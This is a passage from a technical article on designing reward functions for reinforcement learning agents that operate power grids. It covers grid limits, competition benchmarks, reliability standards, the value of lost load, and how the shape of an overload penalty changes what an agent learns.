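# Reward design for safety-critical power grid control with reinforcement learning

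## Power grid control and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. After each decision the agent receives a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. For an agent that controls a power grid, the reward must account for operating cost, equipment limits and the risk of blackouts. Reward design means finding a formula that does this. A poor formula can produce an agent that scores well in training but runs the grid dangerously.

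### What grid operators control

A power grid has a transmission layer, which carries electricity over long distances at 100,000 to 765,000 volts because high voltage reduces losses, and a distribution layer, which delivers it to homes and businesses at lower voltage. Lines meet at substations, which also connect generators and consumers. Transmission system operators, such as RTE in France, run the transmission layer. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three conditions that these operators must maintain at all times: generation matches consumption, voltage stays within a safe range, and the flow on each line stays below the line's thermal limit. Above that limit, the line overheats and may sag dangerously close to the ground.

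A power grid's alternating current has a common nominal frequency (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in the United States). The frequency drops when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Chen, Qu and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning for Selective Key Applications in Power Systems*, describe how conventional control holds it steady. Individual generators respond locally within a few seconds. A central controller, known as automatic generation control, then returns the frequency to its nominal value within minutes, and economic dispatch reschedules the generators over tens of minutes to hours. For voltage control, power electronics adjust within seconds, while transformer taps and capacitor banks change hourly or daily. Operators usually have some minutes to respond to a line overload, because the metal takes time to heat.

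Power spreads over all available paths according to the physics of the circuit, so operators cannot send the output of a particular generator to a particular town. When a line drops out, its flow moves to the remaining lines. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), bring 240 MW into a city. Each carries 80 MW, so the line loading ρ, defined as flow divided by limit, is 0.8. If a storm disconnects one line, the other two carry 120 MW each, and ρ rises to 1.2 on both.

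Automatic protection disconnects overloaded lines to prevent damage. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition environment, in which a line trips if it is overloaded for more than three consecutive five-minute steps, or immediately if ρ exceeds 2. If either of the two lines in the example trips, the other must carry all 240 MW. Its loading rises to 2.4, so it trips immediately and the city loses this supply, a sequence called a cascade.

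If the three lines had been carrying no more than 200 MW, the loss of one would have left the other two at or below their limits. N-1 security is the rule that the grid must stay within limits after the loss of any single component. The rule restricts the three lines to 200 MW, although their combined limit is 300 MW. If the cheapest power station is at the far end, the operator has to buy the rest of the city's power elsewhere at a higher price.

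### One step of reinforcement learning

Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, divides time into five-minute steps. In the example above, a step begins after the storm, when the agent receives an *observation*: the loading of every line, the output of every generator, consumption, the current connections, and the time remaining before each line can be reconnected. The agent then chooses an *action*, for example raising the output of a generator inside the city by 50 MW and lowering that of a remote one by the same amount. Grid2Op checks that the action is allowed and runs a power-flow calculation, which solves the equations of the circuit. The two surviving lines now carry 190 MW between them, so ρ falls to 0.95 on each. The simulator returns a reward and the next state, with new values for demand and wind and solar output, and the cycle repeats.

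The reward for that step could take the form that Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) use in *RL2Grid*, a set of standard test tasks built on Grid2Op:

R = α R_survive + β R_overload + η R_cost

The survival term gives the agent a small positive reward for every step on which the grid still runs. The overload term adds up the spare capacity on the lines, counting overloads as negative, and includes a fixed penalty for each disconnected line. The cost term is zero or negative and penalizes redispatch and energy losses. The designer chooses the weights α, β and η. In the example, the agent's action improves the overload term and worsens the cost term, so the weights determine whether the total reward rises.

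The rule by which an agent picks actions is its *policy*, usually a neural network that takes in the observation and gives a probability for each action. Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards over an episode:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead (12 steps) counts 89% as much as an immediate one, and a reward one day ahead (288 steps) about 6% as much. The return is an expected value because demand, weather and outages differ from episode to episode. Together, the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards are formally called a Markov decision process.

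### The tasks that agents learn

*Topology control* changes where power flows by changing the connections of the grid. An agent can switch a line on or off, or split a substation so that some of its equipment connects to one busbar (a common conductor) and the rest to another. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the amount of connected equipment. For a substation with two busbars, Marchesini and colleagues count 2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1 rearrangements, where L, G and D are the numbers of lines, generators and loads. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55, and single substations in the larger test grids have over 65,000. Topology control is appealing because it costs little, as it only operates breakers that the grid already has. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) note in *Power Grid Topology Control* that such breakers can often withstand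 tens of thousands of operations, though Marchesini and colleagues report some debate about how often operators can switch them without wear.

*Redispatch* changes the planned output of generators, as in the example above, and *curtailment* limits wind or solar power. The action is one continuous number per generator, so the search space is much smaller than for topology changes. But each action costs money, in fuel and in compensation to plant owners.

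In *voltage control*, the agent sets transformer taps, capacitor banks or the reactive power of inverters and similar devices (reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that supports voltage and does no net work). *Frequency control* suits a reward that is simply the negative of the error. Chen and colleagues give an example for a grid of several areas:

r = −Δt · Σᵢ [ (βᵢ Δωᵢ)² + (Σⱼ ΔPᵢⱼ)² ]

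In this formula, Δωᵢ is the frequency deviation in area i, βᵢ is a scaling factor called the frequency bias, ΔPᵢⱼ is the deviation of the flow from area i to area j, and Δt is the step length. Squaring makes a large deviation count far more than several small ones.

*Emergency load shedding* deliberately disconnects some consumers to preserve supply for the others. Chen and colleagues' review includes a 2021 study in which Mukherjee and co-workers trained a two-level hierarchy of agents for this task. A reward for load shedding has to assign a value to the electricity that consumers do not receive, which economists estimate as the value of lost load.

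### Grid2Op, the competitions and RL2Grid

Most of the published work on topology and redispatch grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that RTE launched in 2019. The first edition used a grid of 14 substations and allowed only topology actions. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the organisers' paper on that edition, concluded that learned controllers were feasible but still well short of optimal. The 2020 editions used grids of 36 and 118 substations and added redispatch. One track also introduced an opponent, code that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random times. In 2021 agents had to raise an alarm when they needed a human operator, and the 2022 edition simulated a low-carbon energy mix with less than 3% fossil fuels.

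*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring of the second 2020 competition. Each test scenario lasted one week, or 2,016 steps, and ended early if any consumer lost supply. An immediate blackout scored −100, the result of doing nothing scored 0, completing the week scored 80, and a further 20% saving in operating cost brought the score to 100. The winner averaged 59.26 on the track with the opponent. The score was used only to rank entries. Competitors wrote their own rewards for training, and a high return on a team's reward did not guarantee a high score.

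RL2Grid, designed with several transmission system operators, fixes these choices so that researchers can compare algorithms under the same conditions. Each episode covers a month in about 8,000 five-minute steps, and the tasks use grids of three sizes.

| Substations | Lines | Generators | Loads | Available topology actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 6 | 11 | 209 |
| 36 | 59 | 22 | 37 | 66,978 |
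| 118 | 186 | 62 | 91 or 99 | 72,461 to 73,357 |

The main measure is the survival rate, the share of the month for which the simulated grid stays in operation. Marchesini and colleagues trained three common algorithms, each for at most 48 hours and with a preselected list of 50 topology actions. The best survival rate on the smallest grid was 0.74. On the larger grids, none of the algorithms alone exceeded 0.15, or between four and five days. Adding simple rules borrowed from human operators raised most of these rates. An agent trained under explicit safety constraints did poorly even on the smallest grid.

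All these settings simplify grid control. In the L2RPN environments, the simulator handles voltage and the balance of generation and load, so agents deal mainly with line flows. Agents face random outages but are not required to keep the grid N-1 secure at every step. The data are synthetic, and the grids are small compared with the French transmission grid model in a competition that LF Energy (2026) announced for September 2026, which has 7,000 buses, or connection points. Researchers have begun to add realism in other ways. For instance, *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides control among several agents, as real grids often do.

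### Why the reward is hard to write

A reward for grid control has to combine line loading (a ratio), frequency (in hertz), voltage (in volts) and redispatch (in euros) into a single number, and physics does not determine their relative weights. Redispatch and losses cost money on almost every step, whereas a blackout may not occur in years of operation but outweighs everything else when it does. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) reports that the April 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal caused at least eight deaths and economic damage estimated in the billions of euros. An agent playing a video game can learn to avoid failure by failing many times, but *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan et al., 2020) points out that such trial and error is impossible on a live grid. The agent therefore has to learn in a simulator or from records of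 past operation, and its designer has to decide beforehand how bad each kind of failure is.

### What optimisation already does

Grid operators' standard alternative to reinforcement learning has long been optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator outputs that satisfy the power-flow equations and the equipment limits. A security-constrained version also requires the grid to withstand a list of possible outages. In both, the limits are constraints rather than terms in the objective, so nobody has to assign a monetary cost to an overload.

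Once the calculation also includes how substations are arranged, it becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Van der Sar and colleagues find that many existing methods for splitting substations are slow, consider only a few substations, or replace the true equations with a linear approximation that ignores voltage. Many also treat each moment separately, though an action taken now changes which actions are possible later. A reinforcement learning policy does most of its computation during training, so it answers quickly in use, and it learns over sequences of steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing controllers mostly work well today. They argue for learning because the future grid will have more renewable power, faster fluctuations and many small devices for which no accurate model exists.

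Results so far do not establish that learning-based controllers outperform other methods. An agent based on AlphaZero, the game-playing method that combines a neural network with a search through future moves, won the 2022 competition, but the second- and third-place entries used no learning. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) studied AlphaZero-type agents in *Learning to Run Power Networks* and concluded that reinforcement learning is not sufficient without some domain-specific rules. In the 2026 competition, the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues combined optimisation with short simulations of each candidate action. It completed 189 of 208 week-long test scenarios on a 118-bus grid and made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. The team had also tried learned components in three places and found no detectable benefit from any of them, though they limit this finding to the models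 they tested.

Part of that success came from exploiting a quirk of the competition. The opponent cancels an attack if one of its target lines in the region is already out of service, so the controller deliberately kept such lines disconnected. In local tests it completed 706 of 764 scenarios with this trick and 679 without it, so the trick accounted for only a small part of its performance. Although the controller does not use learning, it still needs hand-chosen weights. It ranks actions by a cost function that multiplies the squared overload by 200 and the curtailed share of renewable output by 0.05.

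## Deciding what the reward should measure

Before choosing multipliers such as the 200 and 0.05 in Krame Kadurha and colleagues' cost function, the designer has to list what the grid must achieve, the unit for each item, who sets its limit, and how long the grid may stay outside that limit. Operating rules already specify much of this, although nobody wrote them with a reward in mind.

### A specification for a small grid

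This example uses a 220-kilovolt grid in continental Europe that supplies one city. As before, three parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect the city to a remote power station. The city has its own gas-fired plant, and there is a wind farm nearby. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* contains the main operating rules. It sets ranges for frequency and voltage but leaves the limit of each line to the transmission operator. The table gives voltage in per unit, a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 per unit is 231 kilovolts here.

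| What to measure | Unit | Source of the limit | Breach tolerated | Can money pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply to customers | MWh not delivered | National rules and load-shedding plans | None, except as a last resort | In part, through the value of lost load |
| Frequency | Hz | European Commission: 50 ± 0.05 | 15 minutes; 5 minutes beyond ± 0.1; none beyond ± 0.2 | No |
| Voltage | Per unit | European Commission: 0.90 to 1.118 | 20 to 60 minutes, up to 1.15 | No |
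| Line loading | Flow divided by limit (ρ) | The line's owner or operator | Minutes to hours, depending on the rating | No |
| Redispatch cost | € | No limit; contracts and market prices | Not applicable | Yes |
| Energy losses | MWh | No operating limit | Not applicable | Yes, at the price of energy |
| Curtailed renewable power | MWh | No operating limit | Not applicable | Yes, through compensation, though this leaves out extra emissions |
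| Switching wear | Operations per breaker | Manufacturer and operator | Wear accumulates over the breaker's life | Yes, as maintenance |

An operator cannot pay a fee for leaving the voltage too high, but cost does affect the choice of remedy. The European Commission requires operators to choose the most effective and economically efficient action that deals with the problem. As an exception, an operator may decide against a remedy that costs money if the consequences stay local and need no coordination with neighbours. The specification should therefore record which lines could start a wider disturbance, because an overload on one of those should be treated differently from an overload on a line that supplies a single factory.

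The monetary rows can overlap. If the reward includes the fuel cost of all generation, it already covers the energy lost in the lines, and a separate losses term would count that energy twice. Curtailing 20 MW of wind for an hour might cost €1,200 in compensation and €1,800 for replacement power from the gas plant. Both costs count, but the €1,800 should appear under either redispatch or curtailment, not both.

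Switching wear looks cheap by comparison. A breaker that costs €100,000 to replace and lasts 10,000 operations loses €10 of value per operation (all these prices are illustrative). But a charge for wear does not cover the risk that a topology change itself causes a failure or short circuit, which the European rules also require operators to consider.

### Instantaneous and time-limited limits

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step, from cumulative constraints, which bound a sum or an average over time. Power balance at each connection point, equipment limits and battery capacity typically must never be violated, while some voltage and line limits can be exceeded temporarily. Marchesini and colleagues judge that instantaneous constraints describe grid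 safety better, but that cumulative ones are often easier to fit into existing learning algorithms.

Continental Europe limits the size of grid frequency deviations, how long each one lasts, and their total duration per year. A lasting deviation of up to 0.05 Hz is normal. The grid enters the *alert state* if the deviation stays above 0.05 Hz for more than 15 minutes, or above 0.1 Hz for more than 5 minutes. A lasting deviation above 0.2 Hz puts it in the *emergency state* immediately. The European Commission also sets a target of at most 15,000 minutes a year outside the 0.05 Hz range, which is about 3% of the time. An agent rewarded only for a low average frequency error over a year could meet that target and still let the grid enter the alert state.

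The permitted voltage range depends on the grid's location and voltage level. In continental Europe, the upper limit for indefinite operation is 1.118 per unit on grids between 110 and 300 kilovolts, and 1.05 on those from 300 to 400 kilovolts. Above 1.118, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/1388* (2016) requires large customers and distribution networks to withstand up to 1.15 per unit for a period that each transmission operator sets between 20 and 60 minutes. Designers often use a simpler band. One voltage-control study that Su and colleagues describe counts any deviation beyond 0.05 per unit as a violation. On a 220-kilovolt grid, that rule would penalize a voltage of 1.08, which European rules permit indefinitely. A designer may want such a margin, but should record it as a design choice, not a legal limit.

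Line ratings depend most directly on time. New York's grid operator, NYISO, gives each facility a normal, a long-term emergency and a short-term emergency rating (*Transmission Facility Ratings*). The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission requires emergency ratings to have a physical basis, so their assumptions must reflect a specific, finite duration and cannot simply repeat those behind the normal rating (FERC, 2023). *Understanding PJM Ratings*, a guide by the software firm Simple Thread, gives typical durations for PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States: 24 hours for the normal rating, 15 minutes to 4 hours for the emergency rating, and up to 15 minutes for the final "load dump" rating. Above the load dump rating, operators have almost no time to act.

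These ratings change what counts as safe in the three-line example. Suppose each line has a normal rating of 100 MW and a 15-minute emergency rating of 120 MW. If one line fails while the three carry 240 MW, ρ on the other two is 1.2 against the normal rating, as before, but only 1.0 against the emergency rating. The European Commission allows this temporary overload after an outage if the operator has prepared a remedy and can complete it in time. The N-1 limit on the three lines therefore rises from 200 to 240 MW, but only while the city's gas plant can add 40 MW within 15 minutes. A reward that measures ρ only against the normal rating would push the agent to pay for redispatch that the rules do not require. But if the reward used the emergency rating without checking the gas plant, the agent could load the lines to 240 MW even when the plant could not relieve them in time after an outage.

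The rating also changes with the weather. The American Public Power Association reports that cold and windy conditions can raise a line's usable capacity by 10% to 40%, and that PJM has adjusted its ratings hourly since March 4, 2026. A flow of 105 MW gives a ρ of 1.05 against a fixed limit of 100 MW, but 0.95 if the weather has raised that limit by 10%. The formula for ρ should therefore use the rating in effect at each step.

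Measuring N-1 security requires simulating outages that have not happened, and European operators must simulate a list of possible outages at least every 15 minutes. The grid can be in the alert state while every present flow and voltage is within limits, so a reward based only on present line loading cannot reflect that state. The European Commission suspends the N-1 rule during switching sequences and while the operator prepares and carries out a remedy.

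A cumulative constraint cannot express most of these timed rules exactly. Twelve separate five-minute overloads and a single one-hour overload both add up to 60 minutes, but only the one-hour overload outlasts a 15-minute rating. To tell them apart, the reward needs a counter of consecutive time in breach. The agent's observation must include the same counter, or situations that look identical to the agent could earn different rewards. Step length also matters, because a 15-minute rating spans three of Grid2Op's five-minute steps, while a ten-second frequency dip can begin and end between two of them.

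### The value of lost load

The supply row of the table is the hardest to convert into money. The value of lost load estimates what undelivered electricity costs the people who wanted to use it, usually in euros or dollars per MWh. It is far higher than the price of electricity, because a business that loses power also loses the work it would have done, and a household loses heating, light and food in the freezer.

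Economists estimate the value of lost load in several ways, and the choice of method alone can change the estimate several-fold. One method is to divide economic output by electricity use. If a region produces €100 billion of output a year with 20 million MWh, the value is €5,000 per MWh. Another is to ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage. If a household would pay €15 to avoid losing one hour's supply, during which it would have used half a kilowatt-hour, the value is €30,000 per MWh. These figures are illustrative. The first method assumes that output falls in proportion to the missing electricity, and it leaves out the value of leisure. The second depends on how well people can imagine an outage they may never have had. Results also vary with the type of customer, the season, the time of day, the length of the outage and whether customers were warned.

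Suppose a fault in the example grid cuts off 50 MW of demand for two hours:

Outage cost = 50 MW × 2 h × value of lost load

Suppose an outage would deprive a city of 100 MWh, and the agent could prevent it with redispatch that costs €6,000. At €5,000 per MWh the outage would cost €500,000, and at €30,000 it would cost €3 million. On expected cost alone, the redispatch is worthwhile if the probability of an outage without it is above 1.2% at the low value, or above 0.2% at the high value. Between those probabilities, whether the agent acts depends on which survey or statistic the value comes from.

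Neither figure captures all the harm an outage does. A person who relies on a ventilator or a dialysis machine at home can die in an outage that merely inconveniences most of the neighbours, and an average over all customers hides this. Damage also grows unevenly with time. A hospital may run on its backup generators for many hours and then lose them, so the last MWh not delivered in a long outage can do far more harm than the first. The 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal, with its reported deaths, suggests that a large blackout does more harm than many small ones combined, since it also stops the transport, communications and water pumps that people would otherwise turn to.

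A reward that uses a different value for each district can also concentrate outages on the same residents. Surveys of willingness to pay partly measure ability to pay, and output per MWh is low in districts with few businesses. If one district has a value of €5,000 per MWh and another €30,000, an agent that must shed 25 MW will choose the first district at every shortage. A single value for everyone removes that bias, but it also treats a hospital and an advertising screen alike.

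These choices belong to public authorities and the utilities that answer to them. Utilities usually draw up the list of circuits to disconnect, under rules from regulators or governments, and keep those serving hospitals and emergency services connected for as long as possible. PJM's *Manual 13* (2026), which covers emergency operations, includes tables that allocate manual load shedding. The European Commission lists manual load shedding among the remedies open to an operator and has operators report the energy not supplied each year, but that total does not show who lost power. A reward designer should take the priority order from the responsible body and put it in the specification. If no order exists, the designer should ask for one, because otherwise the values in the reward will set the order.

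### A reward that cites a standard

Some designers look to a reliability standard for their reward. Shamseldein (2026), in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control*, does so for a controller that adjusts 48 generators in a 140-bus model of the northeastern North American grid. The controller is a neural network that learns from recorded control sequences, and a separate safety check can reject its actions. The reward at each step is:

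r = −( λ_f |Δf| + λ_ace |ACE| + λ_c C + λ_v Ψ )

Δf is the frequency deviation in hertz, and C is the generators' operating cost in dollars per hour. ACE, the area control error, is the gap in MW between an area's actual and scheduled exchange with its neighbours, corrected for the support it should provide them when frequency deviates. Ψ is the sum of line overloads in MW and voltage violations in per unit. The weights, in the order of the formula, are 1, 1, 0.1 and 10.

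Shamseldein writes that this reward aligns the agent with BAL-003, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and justifies the weights only by saying that frequency control should dominate cost. The standard, *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting*, compares an area's power exchange about 16 seconds before a sudden loss of generation with the exchange 20 to 52 seconds after it. If frequency falls by 0.05 Hz and the area sends out 60 MW more, its response is 120 MW per 0.1 Hz. The area's median response over a year's events must meet its obligation. This mostly tests how generators react automatically in the first minute, whereas Shamseldein's controller performs the slower correction that follows. BAL-003 sets a coefficient used to calculate ACE, but it contains no limit on ACE, no cost term and no weights.

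In the units the paper gives, the weights also mean that cost can easily outweigh frequency, the reverse of the stated aim. With a weight of 1 on hertz and 0.1 on dollars per hour, a deviation of 1 Hz counts as much as $10 per hour of extra generation cost. A drop to 59.4 Hz, where the paper's model starts to disconnect customers automatically, therefore counts as much as $6 per hour. An overload of 1 MW counts as much as $100 per hour, and a voltage 0.05 per unit outside its band counts as much as $5 per hour. Rescaling the terms before adding them would change these rates, but the paper doesn't mention this step.

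The experiments do not show whether the weights are good. Shamseldein varied the length of the controller's memory, the time step, the amount of training data and the inertia of the grid, but reported no runs with other weights. The simulator also forces generation and demand to balance at every step, so the learned controller and the conventional one reached the same lowest frequency, 59.407 Hz. The learned controller cut the accumulated ACE from a small 0.26 MW-seconds to almost zero. Its average dispatch cost was about 2% higher, well within the variation between episodes.

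A different standard, NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, does limit ACE. The limit depends on the current frequency and applies only when an area's ACE makes the frequency error worse, so an area that generates too much while frequency is low faces no limit. For an area in the Eastern Interconnection with a frequency coefficient of 100 MW per 0.1 Hz, ACE may fall to −108 MW when frequency is 0.027 Hz too low, but only to −54 MW when it is 0.054 Hz too low. The area may exceed the limit for up to 30 consecutive minutes.

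Shamseldein's reward, by contrast, penalizes ACE of either sign. If frequency is low and an area has a surplus of 80 MW, the ACE term subtracts 80 points, which the agent can recover by cutting generation that the rest of the grid needs. The frequency term is too small to prevent this, since a 0.01 Hz change in frequency moves the reward by only 0.01 points. NERC had a similar problem with an older measure, CPS2. According to NERC's *BAL-001-2 Background Document* (2013), CPS2 often directed operators to move their ACE in the direction that would hurt frequency, and NERC proposed the present limit to replace it.

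The same standard defines a measure that a reward could use almost directly. Each minute, the area's ACE, converted to hertz, is multiplied by the frequency error. The yearly average of this product must not exceed the square of a target (0.018 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection). For the area above, an ACE of −54 MW when frequency is 0.018 Hz below schedule scores three times the permitted average, while an ACE of +54 MW scores minus three times because it helps correct the frequency. A designer who used this product, together with a 30-minute counter for the limit, could trace both terms to the standard, but would still have to decide how much generation cost the agent should accept to improve the score.

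## Shaping the penalty around an operating limit

Once the specification lists the limits, the designer has to choose how the reward changes as a quantity approaches and crosses each one. The agent learns by comparing the returns that follow different actions, so only differences in reward affect what it learns. If a line at 105% of its limit receives the same penalty as a line at 150%, the agent has no reason to reduce an overload from 150% to 105%. If the reward starts falling steeply while a line is still far below its limit, the agent will give up other reward to keep spare capacity that the grid does not need.

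### Counting, linear and quadratic penalties

The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every limit in breach. A linear penalty charges for the excess, max(ρ − 1, 0), and a quadratic one charges for the square of the excess. With a weight of 1, they give these values:

| Overloads | Count | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line at 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One line at 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
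| Two lines at 1.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| One line at 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the penalty counts overloaded lines, an agent that reduces a line's loading from 1.5 to 1.1 times its limit gets no reward for the improvement. It has to find, by chance, an action that clears the overload completely. A linear penalty on the excess loading shrinks with any reduction in the overload, but it is the same for one line at 1.2 as for two lines at 1.1. A quadratic penalty is twice as large for the one line at 1.2.

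The drawback of the quadratic form is that it barely penalizes a small breach. Suppose reducing a line's loading ρ lowers the rest of the agent's reward by 4 points per unit, and the penalty weight is 200. Under a linear penalty, each unit of relief reduces the penalty by 200 points, so the agent brings the line down to its limit. Under a quadratic penalty, further relief reduces the penalty at a rate of 2 × 200 × (ρ − 1), which falls to 4 at ρ = 1.01, so the agent stops there and leaves the line 1% overloaded. A higher weight shrinks the remaining overload but never removes it, so a designer who wants a quadratic penalty should start it slightly below the real limit.

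In *Look-Ahead AC Optimal Power Flow*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used linear penalties to train an agent that schedules 54 generators on a 126-bus grid. The reward is the negative of generation cost, minus separate penalties for active power, reactive power, ramping, line loading and voltage. Each penalty has its own weight and adds up how far all the generators, lines or buses are outside their limits. With the penalties alone, training settled at a large negative reward and did not produce a usable policy until the team added a step that corrects the agent's generator outputs before they reach the simulator.

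Designers still have to choose a penalty's shape when they keep violations out of the reward. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025), a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, records violations as a separate cost. Its grid-storage task measures each violation by how far a value falls outside its permitted range.

### Four rewards for line loading

Most agents for topology control receive a reward that already changes below the limit. van der Sar and colleagues catalogue four such formulas.

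The *margin reward* adds up a score for the spare capacity on every line:

R_margin = Σ [ 1 − (1 − M)² ], where M = max(0, 1 − ρ)

A line below its limit therefore contributes 1 − ρ², and a line at or above its limit contributes 0.

The *worst-line reward* depends only on the highest loading in the grid, ρ_max:

R_worst = 2 − ρ_max if ρ_max < 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ_max otherwise

The *energy-loss reward* does not use line limits at all. It divides the power that consumers receive by the power that generators produce:

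R_loss = (total load / total generation) − 0.9

The *exponential overload reward* comes from the AlphaZero-based agent that won the 2022 competition:

R_exp = exp(−u − 0.5 n)

Here n is the number of disconnected lines. If any lines are overloaded, u is the sum of their loadings. If none are, u is the amount by which ρ_max exceeds 0.5, or zero if it does not.

To compare the formulas, take three lines with equal limits and equal resistance in a meshed grid, where the flows need not be equal. In one state, the loadings are 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1. In the other, all three are 0.7. For the energy-loss reward, assume that consumers use 1,000 MW, each line loses 10 MW at full load, and there are no other losses.

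| Reward | Loadings 0.2, 0.2, 1.1 | Loadings 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.92 | 1.53 |
| Worst line | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Energy loss | 0.087 | 0.086 |
| Exponential overload | 0.33 | 0.82 |

The margin reward gives the overloaded grid the higher score. The two lightly loaded lines score 0.96 each, and the overloaded line cannot score below zero to offset them. The total score also does not fall as the overload grows. Loadings of 0.2, 0.2 and 2.0 still score 1.92, whereas the same total loading spread evenly, at 0.8 per line, scores only 1.08. An agent could therefore increase its reward by concentrating flow on one line.

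The energy-loss reward also scores the overloaded state higher, though by a small margin. Losses grow with the square of the current, so they are proportional to 0.2² + 0.2² + 1.1² = 1.29 in the overloaded state and to 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 in the other. Van der Sar and colleagues point out that overloads tend to increase losses, which is why this reward can work in practice, but the example shows that they don't always do so.

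In Grid2Op the overloaded line would soon trip, but the later rewards would not necessarily correct the error. Suppose the line at 1.1 trips and its flow divides equally between the other two, which rise to 0.75. The margin formula treats the disconnected line as having no flow and gives it the full score of 1. The total is 1.88, still above the 1.53 of the intact grid. The worst-line reward is only slightly lower than for the intact grid, at 1.25 compared with 1.3. Only the exponential reward falls clearly, from 0.82 to 0.47, because it counts how many lines are disconnected.

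Designers have fixed the margin reward by adding a penalty for loading above the limit. The reward for one 2020 agent in the survey subtracts 50 times the excess loading of each line. This lowers the score of the overloaded state from 1.92 to −3.08 and leaves the other state at 1.53. RL2Grid's overload term also penalizes disconnected lines, so it addresses both problems.

A reward based on the worst line has a different weakness. It gives −0.2 whether one line is at 1.1 or all three are. If no available action relieves the worst line, the agent gets no credit for relieving the others. A sum over all lines credits each one, but in a large grid a single overload is only a small part of the total. On RL2Grid's largest grid, with 186 lines, a rise from 0.9 to 1.0 on one line lowers the average margin score by only 0.001. Ordinary changes in demand can easily shift the loads on the other 185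 lines enough to hide that drop.

The exponential reward combines the two approaches, but it makes the number of overloads matter more than their size, because u adds up the full loadings of overloaded lines and not just the excess. One line at 1.5 gives a reward of 0.22, while two lines at 1.01 give 0.13. A designer who considers the single 50% overload more dangerous should sum ρ − 1 instead and add a separate penalty for each overloaded line.

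### The jump at 95% loading

The worst-line reward drops from 1.05 just below a loading of 0.95 to 0.10 at 0.95. This drop of 0.95 is as large as the fall in reward between an empty grid and one loaded just below the threshold. At the real limit, ρ = 1, the reward passes smoothly through zero.

The jump gives the agent a strong reason to act before an overload begins, but it also makes learning noisier. Loadings of 0.949 and 0.951 are almost the same, yet a small change in demand can determine which reward the agent receives. Because the agent estimates the value of an action from a limited number of episodes, these chance crossings add variance to the estimate. Many algorithms also train a second neural network to predict the return. This network fits a gradual slope more easily than a sudden step, so its predictions are likely to be worst near 0.95.

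Many agents make their decisions in that range. Most topology agents have an *activation threshold*, a loading below which a fixed rule takes no action, and the median threshold in the survey is 0.95. An action that lowers ρ_max from 0.96 to 0.94 gains 0.98 points on that step. Lowering it further to 0.84 adds only 0.10, although the extra margin could prevent another crossing a few minutes later. The agent can still learn the value of that margin from later rewards, but only after it has experienced enough crossings to estimate the risk.

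A steeper slope avoids the jump. For example, the reward could remain 2 − ρ_max up to a loading of 0.95 and then become 1.05 − 20(ρ_max − 0.95). It would fall to 0.05 at the limit and to −1.95 at a loading of 1.1.

Experiments have not yet shown how much these differences matter. Van der Sar and colleagues trained agents with six rewards on the 14-substation grid, using the widely used learning algorithm proximal policy optimization and five random seeds per reward. Without an opponent, the agents survived between 84% and 89% of time steps on average, and their survey concludes that the choice of reward has minimal impact. The margin reward did as well as most of the others despite its error in the three-line example. Overloads occurred in 0.008% of its agents' steps, compared with 0.016% for the worst-line reward.

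The same comparison also contains larger differences. When the team trained agents against an opponent and then tested them without it, survival ranged from 45% to 74%:

| Reward during training | Steps survived without an opponent |
|---|---|
| Exponential overload | 74% |
| Constant (1 per step survived) | 69% |
| Margin | 58% |
| Energy loss | 57% |
| Worst line | 46% |
| Margin with a large end-of-episode bonus and penalty | 45% |

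This spread doesn't seem minimal, but it can't be attributed to shape alone, because the rewards also differ greatly in scale and the team used the same learning settings for all of them. With the opponent present, every agent failed early, at 4% to 6% of steps. The constant reward came second even though it contains no information about line loading. On a small grid, an agent can apparently learn much of what it needs from the simulator's trip rules, especially when fixed rules already decide when it acts and reconnect lines for it.

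### Barrier shapes for voltage

Voltage must stay between an upper and a lower limit. Solar inverters can raise or lower local voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, but the extra current can increase line losses. A reward that penalizes every deviation from nominal voltage can therefore lead the controller to waste energy correcting harmless deviations within those limits.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, compared three penalty shapes for this task. Each inverter has its own agent, and all agents receive the same reward:

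r = −(average of l(v) over all buses) − α · (average reactive power of the inverters)

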